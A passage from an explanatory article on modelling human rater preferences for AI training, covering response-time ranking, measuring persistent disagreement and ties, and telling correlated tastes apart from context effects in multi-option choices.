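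*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption. It uses only the order of response times within one rater's answers, or within some other similar group, so a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. But it is no longer guaranteed to recover the average utility, and it usually needs to know which rater gave which answer. Response times also did poorly in its test on real comparisons of text.

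### Letting raters decline to choose

Some raters have no preference between two responses, and a form with only two options hides this. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) distinguish three quantities for each question: the average direction of preference, persistent disagreement (the variance between raters in how they lean), and the share of answers that are really ties, refusals or "can't compare". Single forced choices reveal only the average direction.

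For example, A could win half of its comparisons with B for any of the following reasons.

| Population | Rater repeats an earlier answer | Rater uses a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | never |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 100% | never |
| Nobody has a preference, and raters guess if forced | 50% | always |

A developer might want to average out the variation when individual raters waver, train separate policies when raters fall into two camps, and rewrite the question when nobody can answer it. Asking the same raters again identifies the two camps, and a "can't answer" button identifies the raters who cannot answer, so distinguishing all three cases requires both kinds of data.

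Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater contradicts their own earlier answer, is exactly half the persistent disagreement. In the 70/30 population, the two rates are 50% and 29%. The same comparison would help interpret the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters. If the raters all shared the same utilities and their answers varied only by chance, each would also repeat their own earlier answer about 73% of the time. If they had fixed opinions, they would repeat it 100% of the time.

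Measuring these quantities separately for each question takes a lot of data. Suppose the developer sorts questions into the three kinds by whether each quantity is above 0.15, and the true values are at least 0.13 away from that threshold. For classifying one question, the theorem guarantees 95% confidence with about 36,000 single choices, 9,100 repeated pairs of choices and 570 choices with the extra button. In simulations, 512 single choices and at most 64 each of the other two were enough. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats only on a small subset of the data.

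The analysis assumes that people without a preference pick each option with equal probability when forced to choose. It also assumes that adding a "no preference" button doesn't change how everyone else answers, although a tired rater may press it to avoid reading. Persistent disagreement needn't reflect different values, because two raters who interpret the guidelines differently can also disagree every time.

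### Correlated tastes or context effects?

When raters choose among three responses, their choices reveal differences in taste because the third response changes the shares of the first two. The theorems assume that this whole change comes from differences in taste, but a third response can also change how an individual rater judges the first two.

Suppose raters see answers of 100, 300 and 600 words, and every pair splits 50/50. When they choose among all three, 40% pick the middle answer and 30% pick each of the others. If the three utilities have equal variances and the middle one is uncorrelated with the others, the correlated probit fits these shares with a correlation of 0.62 between the utilities of the shortest and longest answers. A developer would conclude that people who like very short answers also tend to like very long ones. But the compromise effect could produce the same shares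 even if tastes are unrelated. More data of this kind would make the estimated correlation more precise without showing which explanation is right.

Separating more groups of raters can require longer rankings, which give one response more opportunities to affect the judgement of another. Under the limit that Li and colleagues describe, five groups can require rankings of ten responses, more than the seven options that people can reportedly handle. Repeated pairs and response times avoid the need for a third response, but repeated pairs depend on raters answering afresh each time, and response times depend on raters being equally cautious.

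A developer could test for context effects by having the same raters choose from all three answers and later from the pairs. If choices depend only on taste, someone who picks the 300-word answer from the full set should usually pick it from the pairs that include it. Repeating some of the questions would show how often raters switch answers when the options stay the same, and switching beyond that rate would point to a context effect. The test needs at least three choices per rater and a record of who made them.
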